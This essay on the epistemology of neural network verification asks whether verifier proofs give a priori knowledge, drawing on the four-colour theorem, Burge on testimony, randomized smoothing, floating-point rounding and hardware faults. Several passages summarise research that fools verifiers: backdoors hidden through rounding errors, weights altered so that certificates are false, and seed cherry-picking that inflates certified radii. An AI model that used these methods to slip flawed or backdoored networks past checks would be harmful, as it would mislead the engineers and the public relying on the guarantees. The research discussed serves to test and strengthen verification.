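A list like this is a proof certificate. It shows that q cannot be above 6 in any of the cases. A checker, which is a much simpler program than a verifier, has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that the formula for q is right in each, that no multiplier is negative, and that the sums are correct. It can do this in exact fractions. If someone changed the 6 in the top row to a 5, the inequalities would add up to 3a − 2b ≤ 5, which is not a bound on 4a − 2b, and the checker would reject the certificate.

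Certificates grow quickly, however. Thirty ReLUs that could each be active or inactive allow about a billion cases, and a reader checking one per second nonstop would need 34 years. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting into cases, but the certificate for a network of useful size may still be far too long for anyone to read.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians faced this problem before neural network verification existed. *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), by the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, is about the theorem that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had published a proof in 1977. They reduced the theorem to the claim that each of 1,834 graphs (points joined by lines) has a certain property, and a supercomputer took more than a month to confirm this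 claim. Duede and Davey write in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) that there is still no proof of the theorem that a person could check from beginning to end.

*Revisiting ‘The New 4CT Problem’* describes a traditional view on which a proof is knowable a priori, certain and surveyable, where "surveyable" means that a person can take in the whole of it. Tymoczko thought Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem had a gap at the step done by computer, and that mathematicians had filled it with the result of an experiment. They believed that the graphs had the required property because they believed that the computer had worked properly. If this is right, they knew the theorem empirically, and anyone who learns from a verifier that a network is robust also knows this empirically.

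Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was nothing new, since mathematics had in some sense always been empirical. Someone who does a long multiplication on paper relies on her eyesight and on the ink staying in place. Their reply may imply that every proof longer than a few lines is empirical, which is awkward both for Tymoczko and for anyone who assumes, as we do here, that mathematics is a priori.

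The distinction between relying on something and using it as a premise, which answered Bringsjord's charge against Fetzer, also resolves this problem. The engineer relies on her brain without using it as a premise. The computer's role is less clear. She might rely on it in the same way, or she might treat it as a physical object and take its correct operation as a premise, as the guarantee for the stopping machine does with the chip.

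### Burge's defence and his change of mind

The philosopher Tyler Burge thought the computer was like the brain in this respect. His argument in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) grew out of his work on testimony, which means learning from what others say. He held that people have a right to believe what they understand someone to be presenting as true, unless they have reason to doubt it. They don't first need evidence that the speaker is honest and well informed. Burge called such a right an entitlement, as distinct from a justification, for which a person has reasons.

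In 1993 he had concluded that mathematical knowledge can pass from one person to another and remain a priori. On his account, most people at some point knew Pythagoras' theorem a priori from a teacher, without knowing the proof. But a pupil who is told that the earth is the third planet still knows it empirically, because her knowledge depends on that of astronomers, who learned it by observation.

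Appel and Haken's computer fits this account if it does the sort of thing a mathematician does. Duede and Davey call its program mathematically transparent because the programmers could say at any moment what the machine was doing, for instance that it had reached graph number 1,002 and was testing whether a colouring of one part extended to the whole. People who accept the result have not gone through the steps, but the steps they depend on are mathematical, so their warrant is a priori. (A warrant is whatever gives someone a right to a belief, with or without reasons.) They would lose this warrant if they learned that the machine had been malfunctioning, but they do not need positive evidence that it was working. By contrast, a genius whose explanations nobody can follow offers other people only a track record, which is inductive evidence.

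People must hear or read a message before they can believe it, but Burge's account of testimony held that this perception only causes them to understand the message and adds nothing to their warrant for believing it. Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, argued that perceiving the words does more than cause understanding. She took Burge to assume that a perception can support a belief only if both are about the same things, so that hearing sounds could not support a belief about what somebody said. That assumption is false, because someone who sees a light on in a professor's office has perceptual support for believing that the professor is in, despite seeing only the light.

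Graham, in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, answers that Burge never made this assumption. Burge agreed that people sometimes have to work out what a speaker means from the sounds and the setting, and he could not have counted those cases as empirical if he had held the view Malmgren attributes to him. He compared learning from others to learning a proof in geometry, where a student may need a diagram to grasp the proof, yet what she knows is a priori. Burge also imagined creatures that receive one another's assertions without using the senses, and thought that they could learn from each other a priori. If they could, perhaps our senses also only convey what others assert.

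By 2011 Burge had given up the claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that he came to see it as a large mistake, for a reason none of his critics had found. His earlier argument relied on the fact that a listener can keep her warrant even when she misperceives a particular utterance. He later thought this is possible only because we presume that perception is reliable on the whole, which means perception contributes something after all.

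Graham explains why the comparison with diagrams also fails. A badly drawn or misread triangle can still prompt a student to think of the right proof, and her knowledge comes from grasping that proof. Someone who learns by being told has to get right what the other person said, so accurate hearing is part of what makes this a good way of finding things out. The creatures that communicate without senses may have a priori knowledge of this kind, but human beings work differently. Burge now calls the warrant "barely empirical" because perception does little more than connect two minds.

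Burge's later view fairly clearly implies that the engineer who uses a verifier knows the theorem empirically, if only just. She has to see whether the screen shows "true" or "unknown". If she misreads it, she has learned nothing about the network, and she has no grasp of the proof to fall back on. Duede and Davey defend the opposite conclusion on the basis of the 1998 lecture and do not discuss the retraction. Not everyone accepts the retraction. Graham found that some of his audiences thought Burge should have stood by his original claim, and Begby, in *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's collected papers, suggests that the division into a priori and empirical may be too crude for some complex cases.

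### Finding a proof and checking it

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord offered a different answer to Tymoczko in 2007. They distinguished searching for a proof from checking it. The search may take an enormous program full of shortcuts that nobody fully understands, but this doesn't matter once the program has produced a complete proof that a small checker can go through. They held that such a proof provides justification that is not fundamentally different from that of a proof people can survey, and that it is sensible to call this justification a priori.

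Duede and Davey apply the same idea to machines whose workings are opaque. They imagine training a neural network to recognise which graphs have Appel and Haken's property. Even if the network had never made a mistake, its answers would give only inductive grounds for the theorem. The same goes for a network trained to predict which other networks are robust. An opaque system that writes out its proofs is more useful, because a transparent checker can verify them. In a real case, researchers used a large language model to write and improve programs that search for cap sets, which are sets of points in a certain finite grid with no three adding up to zero. One program found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The output was short enough for people to confirm that no three of the points summed to zero, without needing to understand the model.

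This argument greatly reduces what the engineer has to trust. She can read a short checker and prove a priori that it accepts only certificates that establish the theorem. But she also needs to know that the checker accepted this certificate on this occasion, which is an event in a machine. If the certificate is too long to read, she can learn of that event only by looking at the screen or taking somebody's word for it. So Arkoudas and Bringsjord are right that the proof involves no special science of computers, but her reasons for believing that a proof exists still include an observation.

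How much this matters depends on whether we ask what the engineer knows or what can be known. A reader with enough time and patience could work through the certificate and know the theorem about the network function a priori, although perhaps no one ever will. More time would not help anyone work out by reasoning alone whether the sensor in the second city is dirty. An objection based only on the length of proofs would therefore show something about human limits, but leave open whether someone without those limits could know the whole guarantee a priori.

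### How far verifiers can be trusted

Burge's default right to believe lasts only while there is no reason for doubt, and experience with verifiers has given us some. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that was supposed to be sound and complete. They built networks for which the verifier's rounding errors hid part of the computation, so it declared them robust when they were not. They could also hide a backdoor, a pattern that lets an attacker choose the network's answer.

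For example, in the usual 64-bit number format, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, because the format cannot represent 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it to 10¹⁶. Suppose somebody added −5 times this sum to the score of the stopping machine. A verifier that ignored rounding error would lose the extra term and still report a lower bound of 0.9 on the box, though the exact score would never rise above −2.9 there. This error is in the proof, whatever device later runs the network. Rounding every bound outwards or using exact arithmetic prevents it.

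That attack is several years old and targeted one tool, but verifiers have also given wrong answers without an attacker. VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which many verifiers work on the same problems. Its organisers deduct far more points for a wrong answer than they award for a right one, and their reports have recorded wrong answers. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but a mistaken "true" may go unnoticed until another tool finds a counterexample, unless the verifier has also produced a certificate.

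Some verifiers now do this. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Omri Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to write out a tree of cases, with Farkas multipliers for each. On networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, it almost always produced proofs, with little overhead. Remi Desmartin and colleagues later wrote a checker for these proofs in Imandra, a theorem prover that supports exact arithmetic and can also prove properties of the checker.

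George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, go further in the same direction. Their framework lets people define, run and verify neural networks inside Lean, a programming language and theorem prover in which a small trusted core checks the proofs. Outside verifiers may supply bounds, but these are not trusted until Lean has checked their certificates against the framework's own definition of the network. This is meant to prevent another kind of mistake, in which a correct proof is about the wrong function. Engineers normally export a trained network into a different format for the verifier, and the export may change how the network pads the edges of an image or which inputs it ignores. George and colleagues point out that a robustness certificate for the wrong padding is still a certificate, but not for the intended computation. Their own proofs don't cover the routines that run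 on graphics processors, which they describe as interfaces rather than verified code.

All this makes it more reasonable to believe verifiers' results, but it does not restore an a priori warrant of Burge's kind. Malmgren describes someone who learns a theorem from professor X and then hears from professor Y that X is highly unreliable. Later she catches Y spreading lies about X to discredit him. She can rely on X again, and she knows the theorem, but no longer a priori, because her knowledge now depends on what she found out about Y. An engineer who has read about verifiers giving wrong answers is in a similar position. If she trusts a verifier because it did well in a competition, her trust rests on observation. A proof that the checker is correct addresses her doubts better, and does so a priori, but it does not rule out a fault in the machine running the checker. Running it again on a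 different machine is a sensible precaution, but that is an experiment, so her trust would again rest partly on observation.

### Certificates that rest on random draws

In the cases discussed so far, the computer produces a proof. Randomized smoothing, which works on networks too large for most verifiers, instead gives certificates that depend on a random sample. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard analysis in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

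The method replaces the network function f by a smoothed classifier g. To define g at an input x, imagine adding noise to x over and over again, drawn for each number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The label that f returns most often is g(x). Suppose f returns that label with probability p, which is more than a half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every input within the straight-line distance

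R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average at which a fraction p of the bell curve lies below. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

A reader can calculate p for the stopping machine without drawing any samples. With σ = 0.2, noise around (1.0, 0.5) gives the score an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(2² + 1²), or about 0.45. (This ignores the rare draws that make an input negative.) A score of 0 is about 3.35 standard deviations below the average, so p is about 0.9996 and R is 0.2 × 3.35 = 0.67, which is also the distance from x* to the nearest input on which the original machine drives on. Every step is mathematics, so a reader can know the result a priori.

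For a large network nobody knows how to calculate p, so engineers estimate it. They run the network on many noisy copies of x and count the labels. Suppose that all of 100,000 copies get the same label, and that the engineers accept a probability of 0.001 that the procedure gives a false bound. The lowest value of p that they cannot rule out satisfies

p¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001,

which gives p ≈ 0.99993 and R ≈ 3.8σ. If p were any lower, fewer than one set of draws in a thousand would agree completely. More draws help only slowly. With 1,000 agreeing copies the radius is about 2.5σ, and with a million it is about 4.3σ.

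The figure of 0.001 is an upper limit on the procedure's error rate, not on the probability that a particular certificate is false. Someone who certifies 10,000 inputs this way should expect at most about ten false bounds, without knowing which ones they are.

It is hard to say what kind of knowledge this is. The weights and the noise level determine p, so the statement that p is at least 0.99993 is mathematical, and if it is true, it could not have been false. But the grounds for it look like a pollster's, because they depend on a sample. Given a list of 100,000 noisy inputs, a patient reader could calculate for herself which label each one gets. Those labels are evidence about p, however, only if the list is a fair sample, which requires that the random numbers used to make it were drawn independently from the right bell curve. If the numbers came from electrical noise in a circuit, the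 claim that they were drawn this way is about a physical object, and the evidence for it is empirical.

Most computers produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed rule to a starting number called a seed. This makes the case harder, because a list made by a known rule from a known seed is as much a mathematical object as the digits of π. All the evidence is then mathematical, and Graham reports Burge's view that inductive reasoning from a priori premises can give an a priori warrant. A number theorist who has confirmed by hand that thousands of even numbers are each the sum of two primes has this kind of reason to think the next one will be too. So an engineer who fixed the seed and did every calculation in her head might be said to have a priori, but inductive, grounds for the radius.

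But once the seed is fixed, the procedure is no longer random, and it is no longer obvious what the 0.001 refers to. The seed could also be chosen to give a better result. If p were really 0.9999, about one seed in 22,000 would give 100,000 agreeing labels, so somebody who tried seeds until one worked could publish a radius of 3.8σ where p supports only 3.7σ. The overstatement is small, but the certificate would look exactly like one made honestly, and an outsider would have to find out how the seed was chosen. An engineer who chose the seed herself already knows that, but even she has something weaker than a proof.

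It seems best to call a smoothing certificate empirical as people actually use it, because they take it from a computer and trust the source of the noise. Its conclusion is still about a mathematical function, and a mathematician might one day prove the same bound on p without sampling. Nobody can compute g exactly for a large network, so the deployed classifier has to draw fresh noise and take a vote for each input. Even if the radius is right, an unlucky vote can give a different label from g.

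## Whether the device computes the verified function

Suppose the engineer has worked through the proof herself and knows the theorem about s a priori. She still needs the implementation premise, that on each occasion the device commands a stop exactly when s(x) is above 0. This premise can be false because the chip's arithmetic differs from the proof's, somebody installed a different network, or the chip is faulty. Mathematics can deal with the arithmetic more completely than critics of verification might expect, but it cannot show which network somebody installed or whether the chip works.

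### What it is for a device to compute a function

Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that a physical object computes something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* starts with Hilary Putnam's simple mapping account, on which an object performs a computation if its physical states can stand for the computation's states so that the object's changes mirror the computation's steps. This condition is easy to satisfy. For example, a rock warming in the morning sun may go from temperature T to T + 1, T + 2 and T + 3. If T and T + 2 stand for 0, and the other two temperatures stand for 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, and so counts as computing the same thing as a circuit that keeps reversing its own output.

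Putnam later argued, as did John Searle, that on such an account every sufficiently complex object performs a vast range of computations. This seems to offer a short cut to an a priori guarantee, because if any sufficiently complex object computes s, the engineer knows without looking that the chips in both cities do. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, defends the simple mapping account and accepts that implementing a procedure is something an observer ascribes to an object, rather than an intrinsic property of it.

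The short cut fails even if Schweizer is right. Suppose a bit has flipped in the second city's machine, so that its chip produces −0.5 at x*, and the voltage on the wire from the chip to the brakes is too low to apply them. An observer may reinterpret the physical state that normally stands for −0.5 as standing for 1.5, and conclude that the chip has computed s correctly, but the voltage will still be too low. The implementation premise is about that voltage. It fixes in advance which voltages count as which readings and which voltage counts as "stop", so redescribing the chip afterwards can't make the premise true.

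Most other accounts are stricter. Counterfactual accounts require that the object would also have made the right transitions in other circumstances. The rock fails this test because at temperature T in the evening it would have cooled. Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, requires the object's causal structure to mirror the computation's formal structure. The rock fails again because it is warmed by the sun, not by its earlier temperature. Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account (2024) requires the exact physical state to give an observer exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The rock's temperature gives too much, because it distinguishes the first 1 from the second.

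The stricter accounts of computation suit the engineer better, because she wants to rely on the machine for obstacles it has not yet met. But to apply them, she needs to know what causes the chip's output and what it would do with a reading it has never received, and people find these things out by experiment. So the accounts most useful for a guarantee also take the most observation to apply.

Functions also differ from devices in that they cannot malfunction. The value of s at (1.0, 0.5) is 1.5, and anything with another value there is a different function. A chip can output 1.5 for that input for years and then output −0.5 one morning. The guarantee holds for the chip only if "the chip computes s" means that its output matches s on every occasion, and that one error makes the claim false. If the phrase means only that the makers designed the chip to compute s, it may still be true, but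 it doesn't help the person standing in front of the machine.

### How rounding changes the answer

Even a chip that is working perfectly does not compute with real numbers. Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number in single precision (the usual 32-bit format) and 53 in double precision. Error enters the device's answer in several steps.

1. The device stores each number as the nearest one the format can represent. In single precision 0.7 becomes about 0.69999999.
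2. It rounds the result of each operation. In the standard model of rounding, which Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adopts, the device's result for a sum or product is the exact result times 1 + δ, where δ is no larger than a constant u. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. (Results too large or too small for the format need separate treatment.)
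3. The errors accumulate. When a layer adds up n products, the total can be wrong by up to (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' sizes. For the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, this factor is about 0.0002 in single precision. In half precision, a 16-bit format, it is about 3.5, so the bound no longer says anything useful.
4. The total comes to depend on the order of addition. Take 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ again. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, single precision can represent only every second whole number, so 2²⁴ + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. A device that subtracts first gets 0 and then adds 1, giving 1. In double precision both orders give 1.

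None of this matters much for the stopping machine. Doubling a binary number is exact, so only the final subtraction rounds, and a rounded difference has the same sign as the exact one. So anyone can prove, without examining a chip, that one which follows the usual standard, IEEE 754, commands a stop exactly when s is above 0, for any readings the format can represent and double without overflowing.

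However, the proof depends on the details of the arithmetic. Some software replaces extremely small results with zero, as Murray notes TensorFlow does in single precision. With such software, a score of 10⁻⁴⁰ becomes 0, and the machine drives on although s is positive. No input in the box has a score anywhere near that small, so the machine is still robust there, but a full description of a device has to include more than the fact that it uses floating-point arithmetic.

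In larger networks the sums have thousands of terms, and the software decides the order in which they are added. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call the difference between the verified network and the one that runs the "implementation gap". ONNX, the usual export format for verifiers, does not record the order of operations, and its documentation describes convolution, the main operation in many image networks, in one sentence without a proper mathematical definition. Parallel processing adds further variation. The software for a graphics processor may choose between four algorithms for the same convolution, and other software merges layers to save time. Cordeiro and colleagues cite one study that found a 6% difference in accuracy between platforms, though the study tested a whole image recognition system, including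 camera noise and image processing.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is theoretically sound if every property it certifies holds for the exact network function, and practically sound if every such property holds for the outputs the deployed network can produce. Szász and colleagues proved that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness, even for interval analysis and its variants.

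For example, suppose a verifier computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 from left to right. No step needs rounding, so it returns the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact value. The device adds the same numbers in single precision but in a different order, as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, and gets 0. The verifier's interval is correct for the exact value but doesn't contain the device's output.

More precision in the verifier does not help, because in double precision the interval runs from 1 to 1 whatever the order of operations, while the device may still get 0. A verifier that used single precision and the device's order would place 2²⁴ + 1 between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 and return the interval from 0 to 2, which contains both 0 and 1. If the verifier copies the device's order and precision exactly, its interval always contains the device's result, because rounding to the nearest number never gives a result below that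 of rounding down or above that of rounding up.

If nobody knows the order of addition, the verifier has to allow for every possible order. There are three ways to add three numbers in pairs, and more than 34 million ways to add ten. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness, which is plausible if the only method is to check every order.

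They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks whose weights they had altered to react to features of the deployment environment, such as the order and precision of the operations. With the same weights, one network scored 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in another. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable, so none was practically sound. This matters to anyone who accepts a network from a stranger because it comes with a proof. The tests do not show how often rounding breaks a proven guarantee for an ordinary network, because these networks were deliberately altered to behave this way.

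Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had earlier attacked MIPVerify, the verifier that Zombori and colleagues also attacked, without altering the networks' trained weights. They trained image classifiers to be robust, then changed the brightness of an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that the network was robust there. They searched within the permitted distance of that image for a second one that the running network would classify differently, and found such pairs for each of five implementations of the same network.

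Two of their observations explain why this was possible. Changing a single input number by less than a millionth made the network's scores jump irregularly, even though no ReLU had switched on or off. The five implementations also usually had different errors after the first layer, which only multiplies and adds. Each implementation therefore has its own false guarantees, and a test on one may miss the failures of another.

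Murray measured how much this matters in practice, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that calculates in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. Any false certificate must therefore come from rounding in the running network. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the margin changes between two inputs by at most L times the distance between them. For the stopping machine, L is √5, or about 2.24, when both inputs are positive. Its margin of 1.5 at x* therefore stays positive up to a distance of 1.5/2.24 = 0.67, as before. For larger networks the certifier overestimates L and so certifies smaller distances, which might leave enough room for rounding errors.

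Strictly speaking, the device does not compute the verified function. On three ordinary image classifiers in single precision, Murray found false certificates at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are too small to matter in practice. At the distances previously used to evaluate these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among the certified test images found no false certificates. But after Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger, the same search found 24, 204 and 370 false certificates for the three networks, up to 7.9% of the certificates issued. The altered networks were almost as accurate as the originals, and the certifier could not distinguish between them because it does not account for rounding.

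So rounding is probably a minor danger for a network from an honest source. However, the guarantee then depends on the further premise that this network's rounding errors are small, and a buyer who has only a proof in exact arithmetic has no grounds for that premise.

### Proofs that cover the rounding

The natural reply to Szász and colleagues is to make the rounding part of the theorem, and Murray has done this. In place of the usual condition m(x) > Lε, Murray's certifier requires

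m̂(x) − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here m̂(x) is the margin as the device calculates it, E₁ is a bound on the rounding error in that margin at x, and E₂ is a bound on the error at every input within ε of x. The condition is enough because the exact margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E₁. For any input x′ within ε of x, the exact margin is therefore at least m̂(x) − E₁ − Lε, and the device's margin is at least m̂(x) − E₁ − Lε − E₂. The proof has to use exact margins because rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the device's own output has no Lipschitz constant. The certifier also checks that no number in the calculation can grow too large for the format.

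For the stopping machine, E₁ and E₂ together come to less than 0.0000003, and allowing for them shortens the certified radius by about a ten-millionth. Nor does anyone have to go through millions of orders of addition, since the factor (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 covers every order at once. (Murray checked the theorem in a proof assistant only for adding from first to last. The certifier itself is a Python program without a formal proof.)

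Proofs that account for rounding are harder to obtain. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray could certify for four of the study's six networks, all in single precision.

| Data | Distance | Assuming exact arithmetic | Covering the rounding | Covering it with a double-precision run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
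| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |

The method lost few certificates except on the colour photographs. It lost none in double precision, but in half precision it certified nothing. It also rejected all the false certificates Murray had found earlier.

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and tightened the bounds using what the paper calls measurements of that run. These are results of a fixed calculation on known numbers rather than observations of the device, and a patient person could do the calculation on paper. Using them therefore raises only the question that any other proof by computer raises.

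Other attempts to cover the arithmetic too have been less successful so far. An older verifier, ERAN, accounts for floating-point rounding, but its single-precision version proved almost nothing for four of the five image networks on which Murray compared the two. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, applied general program verifiers to neural networks written as ordinary code. On 912 problems, one of these verifiers, ESBMC, gave no wrong answers in its basic setting, but solved only 162 and ran out of time or memory on the rest. A verifier can also make mistakes even when it models the code instead of an idealised function. Another of the verifiers, PeSCo, wrongly returned "true" for 10 problems, and for 27 when it used a particular version of the mathematical library.

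Networks that use only whole numbers avoid most of these difficulties. Such quantised networks usually work with 8-bit integers, as Cordeiro and colleagues mention. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas verify them against an exact description of each bit's behaviour. Suppose the stopping machine received its readings in hundredths. The box would contain the whole numbers from 80 to 120 for the echo and from 30 to 70 for the clutter, giving 41 × 41 = 1,681 inputs. Someone could check them all by hand in a few days. The lowest score is 2 × 80 − 70 = 90, no step needs rounding, and the order of the steps does not affect the result.

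Overflow can also change the result. On the version of Hoare's four-number computer that returns 3 for anything larger, (3 + 1) − 2 gives 1, but (3 − 2) + 1 gives 2. Whoever verifies the network has to know how the device handles overflow, or prove that no number gets that large.

It seems to me too strong, then, to conclude from Szász and colleagues' experiments that practical soundness is out of reach.

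Given a complete description of a device's arithmetic, people can prove a priori what any device that fits the description will output. The proof leaves open whether the deployed device fits the description, which is the part of the problem Fetzer had in mind.

### Which network is running, and on what

Murray also could not settle by proof whether the device computes the verified function. The experiments ran on an ordinary laptop, with software chosen to avoid TensorFlow's treatment of very small numbers, and Murray tested whether the results conformed to the assumed arithmetic. The theory does not cover specialised hardware or operations that the software has merged, both of which are common in practice.

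When nobody has documented the order in which a system adds numbers, people find it by experiment. *TAO* (2025) mentions FPRev, a tool that uses measurements to work out the order for a given combination of software and hardware. *TAO* itself proposes a method for checking another party's neural network computations. The method accepts a result if it falls within a tolerance that combines proven rounding bounds with error thresholds taken from actual runs. An engineer who uses Murray's bound does not need to know the order, but still needs to know that the chip rounds as the standard requires.

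She also needs to know that the weights in the machine are the ones in the theorem. The usual way to check is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short number, often 256 bits long, that a program calculates from all the bits of a file. Changing a single weight almost certainly changes the hash. If the file in the second city has the same hash as the file she verified, she has excellent reason to believe the two are identical.

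Still, a match does not entail that the two files are identical. A file of a million 32-bit weights can take 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ different forms, but there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so a great many files share each one. People trust a good hash function because nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash, and they think this is hard partly because cryptographers have tried and failed. Somebody also has to calculate the hash in the second city and report it. That report covers only the file in storage at the time of the check, not the copy of the weights in working memory an hour later or the program that multiplies them.

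Build records list the source code, compiler and settings used to make the program. If the process is fully repeatable, a second person can rebuild the program and compare the two versions bit by bit. A match shows that the record is accurate, but not that the compiler translated the source correctly, because both people may have used the same faulty compiler. A proof about the compiler can establish a priori that it translates correctly, but which compiler was used is an empirical fact about the past. Some devices can also sign a report of the software they have loaded, using a secret key stored in the chip. The signature is only as reliable as the engineer's evidence that the key has never left the chip, and for that she normally has to trust the manufacturer.

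### Whether the chip works

A chip with the right file and the right program can still give wrong answers. Operators of large data centres have found processors that occasionally return a wrong result without any error message, a fault known as silent data corruption. *Cores that Don't Count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reports a few such cores per several thousand machines at Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang et al., 2023) reports the fault in about 3.6 of every 10,000 processors, based on a study of more than a million at Alibaba.

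These figures count faulty processors, not wrong answers, and a faulty processor may go wrong only on certain instructions. They also come from data centres, so they may not apply to a chip in a street machine that gets hot in summer. If the Alibaba rate did apply, a manufacturer with 10,000 stopping machines should expect three or four to have a faulty processor, and the chance that none did would be less than 3%. The proof would be equally valid for all 10,000. Nobody could have worked out the rate from the chips' design, because the good and bad chips had the same one.

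A self-test may not find the fault. Hochschild and colleagues describe a core that made a mistake when encrypting data and reversed the mistake when decrypting it. Every message encrypted on that core came back intact if it was decrypted there, but came back as gibberish if it was decrypted on any other core. To discover this, someone had to compare the core with a second device.

Engineers can design machines that tolerate some faults. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each number, and by a theorem it can restore the number if any single bit flips. It would correct the flip that turns the stopping machine's weight of 2 into 0. Another design takes the majority output of three chips. If each chip is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability of about 3q², which is 0.00000003 for q = 0.0001.

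These theorems replace the premise that no faults occur with the weaker premise that not too many occur at once. This is more likely to be true, but it is still a premise about the hardware. Radiation or a failing power supply can flip two bits in the same number, and three chips from one faulty batch may all produce the same error, so the engineer needs evidence about q and about independence. Adding more chips weakens the premise further but doesn't remove it, because a power failure could still stop all of them from applying the brakes.

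## Which inputs a proof can cover without observing any

Even if the chip computes s, the engineer still needs the input premise, that each reading lies in the verified set. In the second city this premise was false because the sensor was dirty. She would not need it as a separate premise if the verified set contained every reading the device can receive, because then nothing that happened to a sensor could produce a reading outside the set. Some useful properties hold for every possible input, but robustness does so only if the network gives every input the same label or sometimes declines to answer.

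### Properties that hold for every input

The simplest example is a limit on the output. Suppose a network steers a vehicle, and its last step replaces any steering angle above 10 degrees with 10 and any below −10 with −10. The final angle then lies between −10 and 10 whatever the camera sends. The proof takes one line and uses no particular input.

However, "every input" has to include odd ones such as "not a number", a special floating-point value that results from operations like dividing zero by zero. Checking whether it is above 10 or below −10 gives false both times, so a carelessly written limiter lets it through. An extra line of code fixes this, and the engineer can work out that she needs it by reading the floating-point standard.

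Monotonicity is a second such property, meaning that raising one input while the others stay the same never lowers the output. The score 2 ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) never falls as the echo x1 gets stronger, so a stronger echo alone can never change "stop" to "drive on". A network can also be made monotonic by construction, by adding λ times the echo to any function g whose value changes by at most λ per unit change in the echo. Raising the echo by t then lowers g by at most λt and adds λt, so the total cannot fall.

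LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, uses monotonic networks to decide which particle collisions to record, and any it doesn't record are permanently lost. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, explain that monotonicity helps keep unusual particles that were absent from the training samples. In simulations, their network was better than an ordinary network of the same size at keeping particles that travelled unusually far before decaying. According to *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), the experiment uses this design on about 40 terabits of data a second.

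A third is a Lipschitz bound, which Murray's certifier uses to limit how fast the output can change. If neither of the stopping machine's readings changes by more than d, the score changes by at most 2d + d = 3d, whatever the initial readings. In a deeper network, multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network, though often a very loose one. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that every network built from standard feed-forward layers, except attention layers, has a Lipschitz bound. Attention, the central operation in language models, multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its output can change arbitrarily fast.

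Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, make a good case for properties of this kind. They train classifiers to detect spam and other abuse, where attackers can choose inputs unlike any in the test data. One classifier, which uses a set of rules rather than a neural network, detects web pages that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such pages often run many background processes called web workers, so adding more of them should never lower a page's suspicion score. During training, a verifier searches for two pages that violate this property, and the program adjusts the classifier so that the pair satisfies it. These steps repeat until no such pair exists. For a classifier of Twitter spam accounts, enforcing five properties at once lowered the detection rate by 5.4% and raised the false alarm rate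 by 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues hold that these properties still hold however the inputs change after deployment. They are right, because a theorem about all inputs stays true whichever inputs occur. So for output limits, monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds, the engineer doesn't need the premise about deployment inputs, and can know a priori that any device computing the function has the property.

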